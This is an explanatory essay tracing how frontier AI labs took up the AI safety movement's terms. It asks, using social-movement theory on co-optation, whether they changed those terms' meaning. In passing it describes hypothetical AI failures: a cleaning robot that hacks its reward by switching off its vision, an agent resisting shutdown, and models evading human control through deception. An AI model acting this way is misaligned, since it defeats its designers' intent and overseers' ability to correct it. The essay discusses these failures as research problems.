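# How frontier AI companies adopted the vocabulary of AI safety, and whether they changed its meaning

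## The movement, the companies and the words they share

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, funders and campaigners who believe advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and want action to prevent it. Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Until the early 2020s, mainly specialists used the movement's vocabulary. Since 2023, the labs have used it in their own policies and in promises to governments, and legislators have written some of it into law. Some observers think a small movement persuaded a powerful industry, while others see co-optation, in which the industry adopted the movement's words without making the changes the movement wanted.

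*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety movement's ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work) as a threat to human survival. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the worry back further, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines came closer to dominance as they grew more efficient. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good and gives very high priority to preventing human extinction, later shaped much of the AI safety movement's direction.

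The AI safety community is small. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and more influence over policy than the group's size would suggest. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account, draws on the same research and stresses the overlapping sources of funding. But the label "AI safety" covers people who disagree sharply, from safety researchers employed by the labs to campaigners who want the labs to stop.

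Three of the shared terms need defining. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a survey question with nearly the same meaning: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and over half put the chance of that outcome at 10% or more. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions, which researchers often try to express mathematically. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make, though a government may have asked for it, as the White House did in July 2023. A company that breaks such a promise usually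 faces no penalty, but it risks its reputation and perhaps the loyalty of its staff.

### What a frame is

Sociologists who study protest movements use the word "frame" for a way of presenting an issue. David Snow and Robert Benford, who developed the theory in the 1980s, divided framing into three parts. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who or what causes it, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to join in.

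A company can describe the dangers of AI in the same words as the safety movement without conceding anything about the remedy. Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. An engineer at the lab and a campaigner might agree that models are gaining dangerous abilities faster than anyone learns to contain them. The engineer concludes that labs should test every model and add safeguards before release, while the campaigner concludes that labs should stop training stronger models. These remedies differ most in how much the company would have to give up.

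People in the movement thought about such choices early. In January 2014 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, discussed them with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit Yudkowsky had co-founded. According to the notes MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt would motivate the problem for other researchers by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and conclude that the field has to learn to avoid unacceptable software errors. This argument did not depend on superintelligence or human extinction. Muehlhauser answered that he had once drafted a similar text, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and that some people were not excited about the framing.

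### Dario Amodei at MIRI, 2013

Three months earlier, on 27 October 2013, Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had gone to argue with MIRI about its strategy. Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics who would later lead research at OpenAI and in 2021 co-found Anthropic, which he runs. In its summary of the meeting, MIRI (2014) described all three as members of the effective altruism community. It also published a 62-page edited transcript.

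The term used that day was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Amodei knew the arguments well and doubted many of them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy by getting them to smile, then covers the world in smiley faces instead once it has the power. Amodei replied that a system able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what pleases them, so giving it such a crude goal would be a very strange design. Yudkowsky answered that the system would fully understand the difference, but its programmers would be mistaken because they had only a record of its good behaviour under earlier conditions. Amodei and Steinhardt still thought this kind of failure was implausible.

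Amodei also suggested that safety and competence might go together, since many of the AIs that could end the world would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that a working AI could still be unsafe. According to MIRI's transcript, Amodei did worry about a system that makes its human users' reactions part of its own plan. He thought the dispute depended largely on transparency, meaning how easily people would be able to read an AI's reasoning and how hard developers would try.

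On tactics, Amodei sided with Karnofsky. Both thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei advised MIRI to explain in ordinary English why the problem mattered and to trust academics to formalise it.

This transcript shows that Amodei cared enough about the subject to debate it for hours, eight years before he had a company to promote, which is strong evidence against the idea that he took up the language to sell a product. Alexander cites it for a stronger claim, that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, but Amodei was mostly questioning other people's warnings. He even left open whether Friendly AI was worth having as a separate field of study.

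Clearer evidence comes from 2017, when Amodei was at OpenAI. In a July interview that Alexander quotes, he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped that a growing number of AI organisations could be brought to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. This is one participant's account, but if it is accurate, the disagreement between the movement and the industry already existed inside OpenAI.

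### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research programme for the machine-learning field. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. They included Steinhardt and John Schulman, who was already a co-founder of OpenAI. Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

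"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with "accidents", which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designer gives the system the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office may switch off its own vision, which is called reward hacking. At other times the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often. A robot that should throw out trash but keep things that might belong to someone cannot ask about every object. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this the problem of scalable oversight. In the remaining cases the objective is right but the learning goes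 wrong. A robot that experiments with a wet mop near an electrical outlet fails at safe exploration. One that carries habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous, lacks robustness to distributional shift.

These problems are hard even at this scale. The obvious way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for any change in its surroundings, but the robot would then also resist changes made by people, and even natural ones.

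MIRI had already raised some of these problems. In 2013 Yudkowsky had proposed, as a concrete open problem, an agent with no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and the 2016 paper mentions the same problem in its pages on side effects. The robot that blinds itself to mess also closely resembles the AI that prefers smiley faces to happiness, the example Amodei had found so hard to believe. But Amodei and colleagues framed the problems differently. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal, and that invoking them invites imprecise speculation. They described their aim as mitigating accident risk, and noted that public discussions often called this "AI safety".

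*Mind the Gap!* credits the paper with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Human extinction, meanwhile, largely dropped out of the technical literature. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by remarking that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One could read this as a tactic for getting respectable academics involved. The 2013 transcript suggests that Amodei, at least, was also sincere, since he had found the exotic failures unconvincing in private too. The word "safety" already covered everything from a broken vase to human extinction several years before the companies began to write safety policies.

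### The OpenAI Charter, 2018

The OpenAI Charter brought the shared vocabulary from research papers into a company's account of its own duties. OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity, and said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it made a promise with few parallels in business. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

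In framing theory's terms, this clause contains a diagnosis, the race, and a remedy that would require a great sacrifice from the company. It is also very loose. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how anyone would estimate the odds, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI proposed a more comfortable remedy. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

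That second remedy, having careful people build the dangerous technology themselves, was circulating in the movement before OpenAI existed. In the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety techniques to whichever project got there first, because the project that succeeded would have to work with an unusual level of concern from the ground up. This makes it harder to argue that the remedy marks the point where commerce bent the movement's message. But OpenAI attached the idea to a product company with investors and competitors, a large change in who would build the technology and under what pressure.

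OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gives it the right incentives. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which has no equivalent of OpenAI's most demanding promise, to stop competing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI has to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The documents don't establish this, because OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026.

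Some founders of Anthropic and OpenAI helped develop the language of AI safety, so "borrowing" is a poor description of how Anthropic came to use it and only partly describes how OpenAI did. Microsoft and Meta, whose founders have no such history, are better examples of borrowers.

### The rival vocabulary

Companies could also use the terms "AI ethics" and "responsible AI". "AI ethics" usually means work on the harms that AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair treatment at work. "Responsible AI" is what companies tend to call their internal programmes for applying ethical principles to products. Various groups published such principles in the late 2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts over a dozen sets after the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Google published its own in June 2018,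 with a pledge to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and Microsoft released its Responsible AI Standard to the public in June 2022.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but that accidents were a separate class of problem. Critics have since argued that this separation did harm. *Studying People to Study AI* reports their complaints that the safety field was ideologically homogeneous, excluded outside voices, and neglected AI's social effects by focusing on technology. It adds that the field has since broadened in response.

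Two American texts that Wang compares show how much the choice of vocabulary matters. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as the prevention of harm, including discrimination, in a system's ordinary use, and its remedies are independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly addressed models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet the requirements of either text and fail those of the other. When the labs began to speak of catastrophe in 2023, they kept the older language but gave most emphasis to the vocabulary of catastrophe, in which the worst harms lie in the future and the labs' own staff are often the people best placed to test for them.

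### Main moments, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments"
- May 2023: the Statement on AI Risk
- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments
- September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy
- October 2023: US Executive Order 14110
- November 2023: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- September 2024: the veto of California's SB 1047
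- July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- September 2025: California's SB 53
- April 2026: OpenAI's "Our principles"
- September 2026: Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier"

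## Co-optation and how to tell it from success

When a company starts to use its critics' words, the critics may have persuaded it, or they may be losing control of what the words mean. The two can look alike for years. Sociologists call the second outcome co-optation. Most of what they know about it comes from studying how farmers, feminists, neighbourhood mediators and environmentalists dealt with governments and companies, long before large AI models existed.

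### What the word means

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic definition of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He described it as the process of "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of ..." to avert threats to its stability or existence. His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders needed the support of the local agricultural establishment, so they handed much of their farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which worked closely with a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. The TVA gained political protection, but in return it retreated from its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs and sided with its new partners against federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant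 farmers.

Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives people seats or titles, which carry a share of the responsibility for its decisions but little of the power. In informal co-optation, it quietly gives ground to people strong enough to hurt it. The farm lobby gained real influence this way, so joining an organisation does not always mean losing to it. A safety researcher employed by a lab might have only a symbolic role or might be changing what the lab builds, and you can't tell which from the job title.

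Later scholars applied the idea to language. Maria Stratigaki (2004), in *The Cooptation of Gender Concepts in EU Policies*, traced the phrase "reconciliation of work and family" through European Union policy. It entered EU policy as a way to make the labour market more equal by getting women and men to share family responsibilities. In the 1990s officials built the phrase into the EU's employment strategy, where it came to mean promoting flexible jobs. A woman could now "reconcile" work and family by working part-time and still doing all the housework. On Stratigaki's account, policymakers co-opt a concept when they keep using it but change its meaning to serve a different purpose. They don't have to intend any harm, since an official whose job is to raise employment can change the phrase's meaning just by using it at work.

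*How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda* (Burke and Bernstein, 2014) describes a more hostile process. It studies Vermont, where the radical strand of gay politics, which Burke and Bernstein call queer, gained a public voice and then lost it. They argue that conservative opponents of gay rights adopted parts of the radicals' discourse "while subverting its intent". Queer arguments then became harder to sustain, presumably because anyone who made them now seemed to be helping conservatives, and they faded from both the mainstream and the alternative gay press. Other scholars had attributed this decline to mainstream gay-rights activists silencing the radicals, or to the movement's reliance on lawsuits.

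These writers disagree about whether co-optation needs an enemy, and about whether it works on people or on language. A useful definition for AI companies has to cover all of these cases, so co-optation here means that the party a movement challenges takes up the movement's words, people or methods without making the change the movement sought. Without that last condition, every successful movement would count as co-opted, because opponents who change their minds also change how they talk.

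### Gamson's table

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson turned the distinction into a test. He examined 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people got what the group had demanded. He counted consultation, negotiation, formal recognition and the inclusion of the group's members in the opponent's organisation as signs of acceptance, and called the gains new advantages. The answers give four outcomes, with the number of groups in brackets.

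| | Won new advantages | Won few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response (20) | Co-optation (5) |
| **Opponents did not accept it** | Pre-emption (6) | Collapse (22) |

Pre-emption, the least familiar of these, means that campaigners get what they asked for but no recognition. A lab would be pre-empting campaigners if it refused to meet them but adopted the safety tests they wanted. A co-opted group gets meetings, photographs and perhaps jobs, but its demands are not met.

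Co-optation was the rarest result in Gamson's sample. Of the 25 groups that opponents accepted, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 that opponents never accepted. This is some reason not to assume that every invitation to a summit will lead to co-optation. But the figures don't show that acceptance helped, because the strongest groups may have won both acceptance and new advantages.

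The test also needs a list of demands, and the AI safety movement has never agreed on one. Suppose a lab consults safety researchers, tests each model before release and keeps training stronger models. An engineer who wanted the tests would call this a full response, while a campaigner who wanted the training to stop would call it co-optation. Both would be using the table correctly, so anyone judging an AI company has to say which demand they are measuring it against.

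### How a movement gets absorbed

Gamson's table records where a group ended up, and *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) tries to describe how a movement gets there. It studies community mediation in the United States, in which a neutral person helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own settlement. The movement arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that seemed expensive, slow and unresponsive to local needs. Its advocates also cared about volunteering, social justice and local control.

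Coy and Hedeen divide what followed into four stages, each with several steps.

1. The movement and the institution engage with each other. Activists point out what is wrong with the courts, and court officials come to see that they need some kind of reform. Both sides have honest reasons to cooperate, since the courts have too many cases and the mediators want some.
2. The institution appropriates the movement's language and techniques. Courts begin to offer something they also call mediation, and draw some activists into planning it.
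3. The institution assimilates the movement's people and transforms its goals. A volunteer centre that depends on a court for cases and money has reason to judge itself by how many cases it clears, and less reason to ask whether its neighbourhood has gained any control.
4. The institution regulates the practice, and the movement has to respond. Once officials set the standards for mediators, activists can accept the rules, fight them or start again elsewhere.

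Much of this happens through what sociologists call channelling, the redirection of a movement's energy into bodies and procedures that the challenged party runs. Channelling doesn't require deceit, and each step can be a reasonable bargain for the activists who take it. Coy and Hedeen closely examine the dilemmas mediators faced in dealing with the courts. By the later stages, though, the activists have much less to bargain with than they had at the start.

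Coy and Hedeen based their model on a single movement, and claim only that other scholars may find all or part of it useful. The AI case doesn't follow the model's order. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had helped develop the language of AI safety themselves, so there was no separate institution that first borrowed the words and later hired the activists. The later stages fit better, because one can still ask whether a lab's needs changed the goals of the people inside it and who ended up setting the standards.

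### Greenpeace and Coca-Cola

In *Subject to Negotiation*, Trumpy (2008) gives conditions for co-optation by a corporation: the company's stated remedy comes to match the movement's, so that both appear to want the same thing; the company does not carry out the remedy; and the movement ignores the gap between the company's words and its conduct.

Trumpy applied this to a dispute between Greenpeace and Coca-Cola over refrigeration. According to SSIR's *Chilling with Greenpeace from the Inside Out*, Greenpeace was famous for dramatic protests, but before the 2000 Olympics it was cooperating unusually closely with the Sydney organisers and their corporate sponsors to create the first "Green Games". The organisers had promised refrigeration without hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Coca-Cola, a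 leading sponsor, still relied on HFC coolers.

At that point Coca-Cola was benefiting from the event's green reputation without doing what the event's green promise required. Greenpeace had a motive to keep quiet, because a scandal would also damage a project it had helped to shape, but it publicly criticized the company anyway. Trumpy lists a news report headlined "Greenpeace Condemns Coke, McDonalds as 'Dirty' Olympic Sponsors". In June 2000, under pressure from this campaign, Coca-Cola promised to stop buying HFC equipment by the 2004 Athens Olympics, wherever it could find affordable alternatives.

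The words "wherever it could find affordable alternatives" could have let Coca-Cola avoid doing anything, but it did spend money. In 2004 it formed an alliance with Unilever and McDonald's, supported by Greenpeace, to develop other refrigerants, and in January 2014 it announced that it had installed its millionth HFC-free cooler. If Coca-Cola was ever attempting co-optation, the attempt failed because Greenpeace refused to overlook the coolers.

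Under Trumpy's conditions, co-optation depends to a surprising extent on the movement. A company that breaks its word for ten years while campaigners protest is dishonest, but it hasn't co-opted anyone. The case was also easy to police, because outsiders can find out whether a cooler contains HFCs. Campaigners who want to know whether a lab's safeguards are adequate have to agree on what "adequate" means, and then they usually have to ask the lab for the information.

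### Compromise, washing and capture

Critics often use "co-optation" for any corporate response they dislike. *Managing Protest* (Balsiger, 2014) sorts companies' responses to protest into avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. Co-optation is not on the list, and a company that adopts its critics' language might be doing several of these.

Compromise is the hardest outcome to tell apart from co-optation, because in both cases the movement gets less than it asked for. In a compromise, both sides give something up and both know what they got. Suppose campaigners demand that labs stop training stronger models, and settle for outside testers who can block a release. They have given up most of their demand but gained a power that the lab would rather keep. If the lab instead appoints testers who can't block anything, and announces that it has met the campaigners'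 concerns, it has co-opted their demand, because it claims to have satisfied them without giving up any control over releases.

"Washing" is an accusation of dishonesty. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert define greenwash as actively spreading misleading information to present an environmentally responsible image. In AI, safetywashing means presenting ordinary product gains as progress in safety. Washing is different from co-optation, because a company can wash its image without affecting the movement that criticises it, and it can co-opt a movement honestly by publishing a weaker definition of a word and persuading everyone to use it.

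Regulatory capture happens to a public authority. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples, American states' limits on truck weights, involved no protest movement. When critics accuse AI companies of seeking rules that would burden smaller rivals, they are alleging capture, and they could be right even if the AI safety movement had got everything it wanted. Capture and co-optation can overlap when a legislator copies a definition from a company's policy, because the company may then have both shaped the law and set the meaning of the movement's terms.

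### When words for show begin to bind

All of this assumes that a company can safely keep using a moral vocabulary just for show. Organisation theorists call the separation of official policy from daily work decoupling, and many of them long thought it was stable. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) argues that decoupling may only be a phase.

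Researchers have studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance dams, mines and power plants. In the early 2000s, environmental groups campaigned against four large banks over the projects they financed. Friends of the Earth, for example, criticized ABN AMRO for financing palm oil production in Indonesia. A coalition of these groups then set out its demands in the Collevecchio Declaration. The four banks and six others responded in June 2003 with their own standard, the Equator Principles. By May 2012, 77 institutions had adopted it, and from 2006 it covered about 80% of cross-border project finance.

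At first this looks like co-optation. The banks had answered the campaigners' list of demands with a list of their own, and a bank could join by issuing a press release. People told Haack and colleagues that some banks invented risk grades such as B+ to avoid ever giving a project the strictest grade, A. Others relabelled project loans as corporate finance, which the Principles did not cover. One banker had met people from a signatory bank who were surprised to learn that it should train its project-finance staff about the environment.

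Haack and colleagues held 42 interviews and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years the banks mostly told a success story about how fast the standard was spreading. Campaigners replied that it was easy to sign and largely for show, and that the banks should "walk the talk". From about 2007 the banks increasingly reported on how they applied the Principles, promised new procedures and training, and admitted, at least indirectly, that earlier efforts had fallen short, as their critics had been saying for years.

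A bank that publicly endorses its critics' values gives them a standard to hold it to, and its managers may change their conduct to avoid embarrassment. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment. The bank also has to hire people to run the standard, and those people acquire an interest in making it matter. In what Haack and colleagues call the Trojan horse story, the standard brings in specialists who gradually spread their concerns through the bank. One such employee described bringing the campaigners' demands to colleagues, who first called them impossible and later found that they could meet them. Representatives of banks that had not signed said they feared the Principles "may get out of control", which is good evidence that some bankers did not think the words were empty.

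The evidence that conduct changed is much weaker. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks, and that their statistics cannot show that criticism caused the new language. Much of that language was in the future tense. A campaigner told them that the banks usually resisted a demand for some years and then offered something similar "but very much watered down; for example, a working group or so".

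Some of their findings would also fit co-optation. Over the same years, moderate campaigners criticised the banks less and praised the better ones, and the share of negative articles in the general and trade press fell from 65% in 2004 to 31% in 2010. Haack and colleagues read this as banks and critics coming to share an understanding. On Trumpy's conditions, the same findings could equally mean that campaigners had stopped noticing the gap. Only evidence from the dams and mines themselves could show which reading is right, and campaigners complained that nobody had collected it.

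Haack and colleagues suggest that low entry requirements helped, a lesson many activists would find hard to accept. Low requirements drew in most of the industry, and the banks that joined then had promises to keep. Strict rules might have produced only a small group of well-behaved banks. This approach takes time, so it makes sense when campaigners can learn from one badly planned dam and improve the next. People who fear a single irreversible catastrophe from AI have less reason to wait for commitment to grow gradually.

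### Aspirational talk

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, make a more general case for tolerance. They argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which most writers on the subject treat as a serious problem, can stimulate improvement. They suggest that talk about ideals can help bring about social change even when the company does not fully live up to them.

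In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues later warned that scholars who treat talk as a kind of action can lose sight of what has to happen between a promise and its fulfilment, and can give the impression that talk is enough. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people often do something by speaking, as a priest does at a wedding. A company that announces a sustainability policy has likewise made a public commitment, even if nobody honours it. But what the announcement brings about depends on how other people respond to it, which the company cannot control.

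Repeated talk without action can also weaken scrutiny. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) considers managers whose talk serves mainly to persuade themselves. Staff may at first pay attention to such talk and scrutinize it, but if it continues while practice stays the same, tensions build and they disengage. The article recommends a more "agonistic" rhetoric, roughly one that leaves room for open disagreement. Its argument is conceptual and has no field data, but it fits the Trojan horse story. Employees can hold a company to its words only while they believe the words are worth fighting over and can say so.

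So the same press release can begin either co-optation or entrapment, and nobody can tell which on the day it appears, not even the people who wrote it.

### Objections to the concept

Some scholars think the idea of co-optation is confused. *The Co-optation of Feminisms* (de Jong and Kimm, 2017) reviews how writers have used it and questions the assumption that a movement's ideas were pure until outsiders spoiled them. Feminists had always disagreed about what feminism was for. A writer who says that governments or companies co-opted feminism has usually picked one version as the real one without saying so.

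This objection applies fully to AI safety, because people disagreed about what "safety" covered years before the labs wrote their policies. Anyone who complains that the labs changed the word's meaning should therefore be able to say whose meaning they changed and when.

But a word's use can shift even if the word never had a pure original meaning. Stratigaki could show how the meaning of "reconciliation" differed between earlier EU policy and the employment strategy, and the comparison holds whether or not the earlier meaning was the true feminist one. Researchers can likewise compare a company's policy with the one it published two years earlier. This avoids the question of who speaks for the movement, but it can show only that a company weakened its own promise, not that the promise was ever what the movement needed.

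The charge of co-optation can also become an insult, because it implies that activists who work with a company are dupes or sell-outs, when they may have thought hard about where they could do the most good. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) reports that some scholars want to keep such moral judgements out of the study of politics altogether, because talk of authenticity is ambiguous and far from activists' own experience. He disagrees, arguing that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms and hold people responsible for it. He proposes the idea of moral authenticity, the importance people place on acting like the kind of person they aspire to be.

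Moral authenticity could help explain why one researcher resigns from a lab and another stays, but it is much less useful for judging whether a movement succeeded. Sincerity and results need separate evidence because a researcher can be true to her ideals without affecting what her employer releases, and an executive who cares only about his reputation can sign a promise that later binds the company.

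Anthropic is also hard to classify. Selznick, Gamson and Trumpy all describe two parties, a challenger and a target, and a company whose founders came partly out of the movement doesn't fit easily into either role. If such a company gradually alters its founders' language to suit its business, the better term may be goal displacement, which sociologists use when an organisation's need to survive and grow crowds out its original purpose. The result would look much the same to campaigners outside the company, but the distinction affects who is to blame and what remedy would work. Keeping a distance from industry protects a movement from being absorbed, but it can't help people who already run the company.

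### Four questions to ask of each term

Comparing dated texts shows whether a term still refers to the same requirements. A company may have a good reason for a change, such as learning that its first rule was badly designed. Change becomes suspicious when each revision requires less of the company that wrote it.

One test of whether a company was persuaded is whether it then gave something up. A promise to do what it would have done anyway is weak evidence. Coca-Cola, for example, had to buy different coolers. For an AI lab, the equivalent might be delaying a release, cancelling a training run or supporting a law that its own lawyers would rather avoid. Such sacrifices also help to distinguish moral entrapment from more talk, and Haack and colleagues lacked evidence of them.

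One test of co-optation is who controls the definition. Outsiders have very little to hold a company to when it sets the threshold, measures itself against it and can rewrite it at will. After campaigners wrote the Collevecchio Declaration, banks wrote the Equator Principles, which became the industry standard. OpenAI's Charter did not say who would judge whether a rival was "value-aligned".

It is hard to interpret why a movement stops pressing a company, because campaigners stop when they have won, when they are tired and when the company has hired them. The timing helps distinguish these cases. Campaigners who stop after the company has done something expensive may well have won, but if they stop after a press release, Trumpy's conditions for co-optation are nearly met.

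## How "frontier AI" went from research shorthand to legal category

"Frontier AI" is a good term to test first because most changes in its meaning can be traced through texts with known dates. Researchers use "the frontier" loosely to mean the best anyone in a field has done so far. In this sense, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it stops being one when better models come out. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, traces the metaphor's use for AI models back to 2018. OpenAI's 2018 Charter used "cutting edge" instead.

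In 2023 governments were asking which AI systems needed new rules, and companies and courts can't easily apply a standard like "the best ones at the moment." Over the next three years, researchers, companies and legislators tied the word "frontier" to dangerous abilities, then to the computing power used in training, and then to the developer's revenue as well.

### Why governance writers chose it

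People who worried about an AI catastrophe already had several names for the systems they feared. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post for people who explain AI risk to officials and other non-specialists, compares six of them. "AGI" put many listeners off because it sounded like science fiction, and some people in AI ethics regarded it as marketing hype. "Superintelligence" sounded even stranger. "Transformative AI" was jargon, and people defined it differently. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, while a later writer took it to mean software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. A commenter on the post quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regretting that the company had doubled down on the term "AGI". He said that GPT-3 was already general,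 but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

"Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" sounded sober but were too broad. A foundation model is any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, so the term includes small and harmless models. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's AI Act already used it for a wider class of systems.

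The forum post also cites evidence that the word "frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who had John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and more recently a proposed Endless Frontier Act. The word let people discuss dangerous models without first settling whether a machine would ever match a human. One expert quoted in the post distrusted terms like "AGI" because they suggest a single identifiable point at which the risk becomes catastrophic.

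The post also lists drawbacks. One person associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism. Industry had settled on the same word, so people who used it might seem more sympathetic to industry. At least some governance writers therefore knew in 2023 about two of the objections that critics would make the following year.

The choice of term also has legal consequences. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that a statute's definition determines what the law covers. If a law leaves a term undefined, courts in many countries will give it its ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts meant.

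### "Frontier AI Regulation", July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues gave the term its most influential early definition. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, launching unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

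The paper's definition covers models that *could* have such abilities, since many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. According to the paper, no model then in use appeared to have these abilities, but regulators should assume that the next generation might. The definition excludes narrow systems, however dangerous, such as a program built only to find toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and other laws can deal with it.

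Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean that the authors or their employers endorse every claim. The acknowledgements include Karnofsky, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. People from both the movement and the industry wrote the paper, so it is hard to say which of the two coined this version of the term.

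Anderljung and colleagues attached the term "frontier AI" to demanding remedies. They wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and considered requiring companies to obtain a licence to release frontier models and perhaps even to develop them. They said that a developer who could not confidently reduce a model's severe risks should not release the model and should consider deleting it. They also acknowledged that regulators who depend on private companies for expertise may end up favouring industry.

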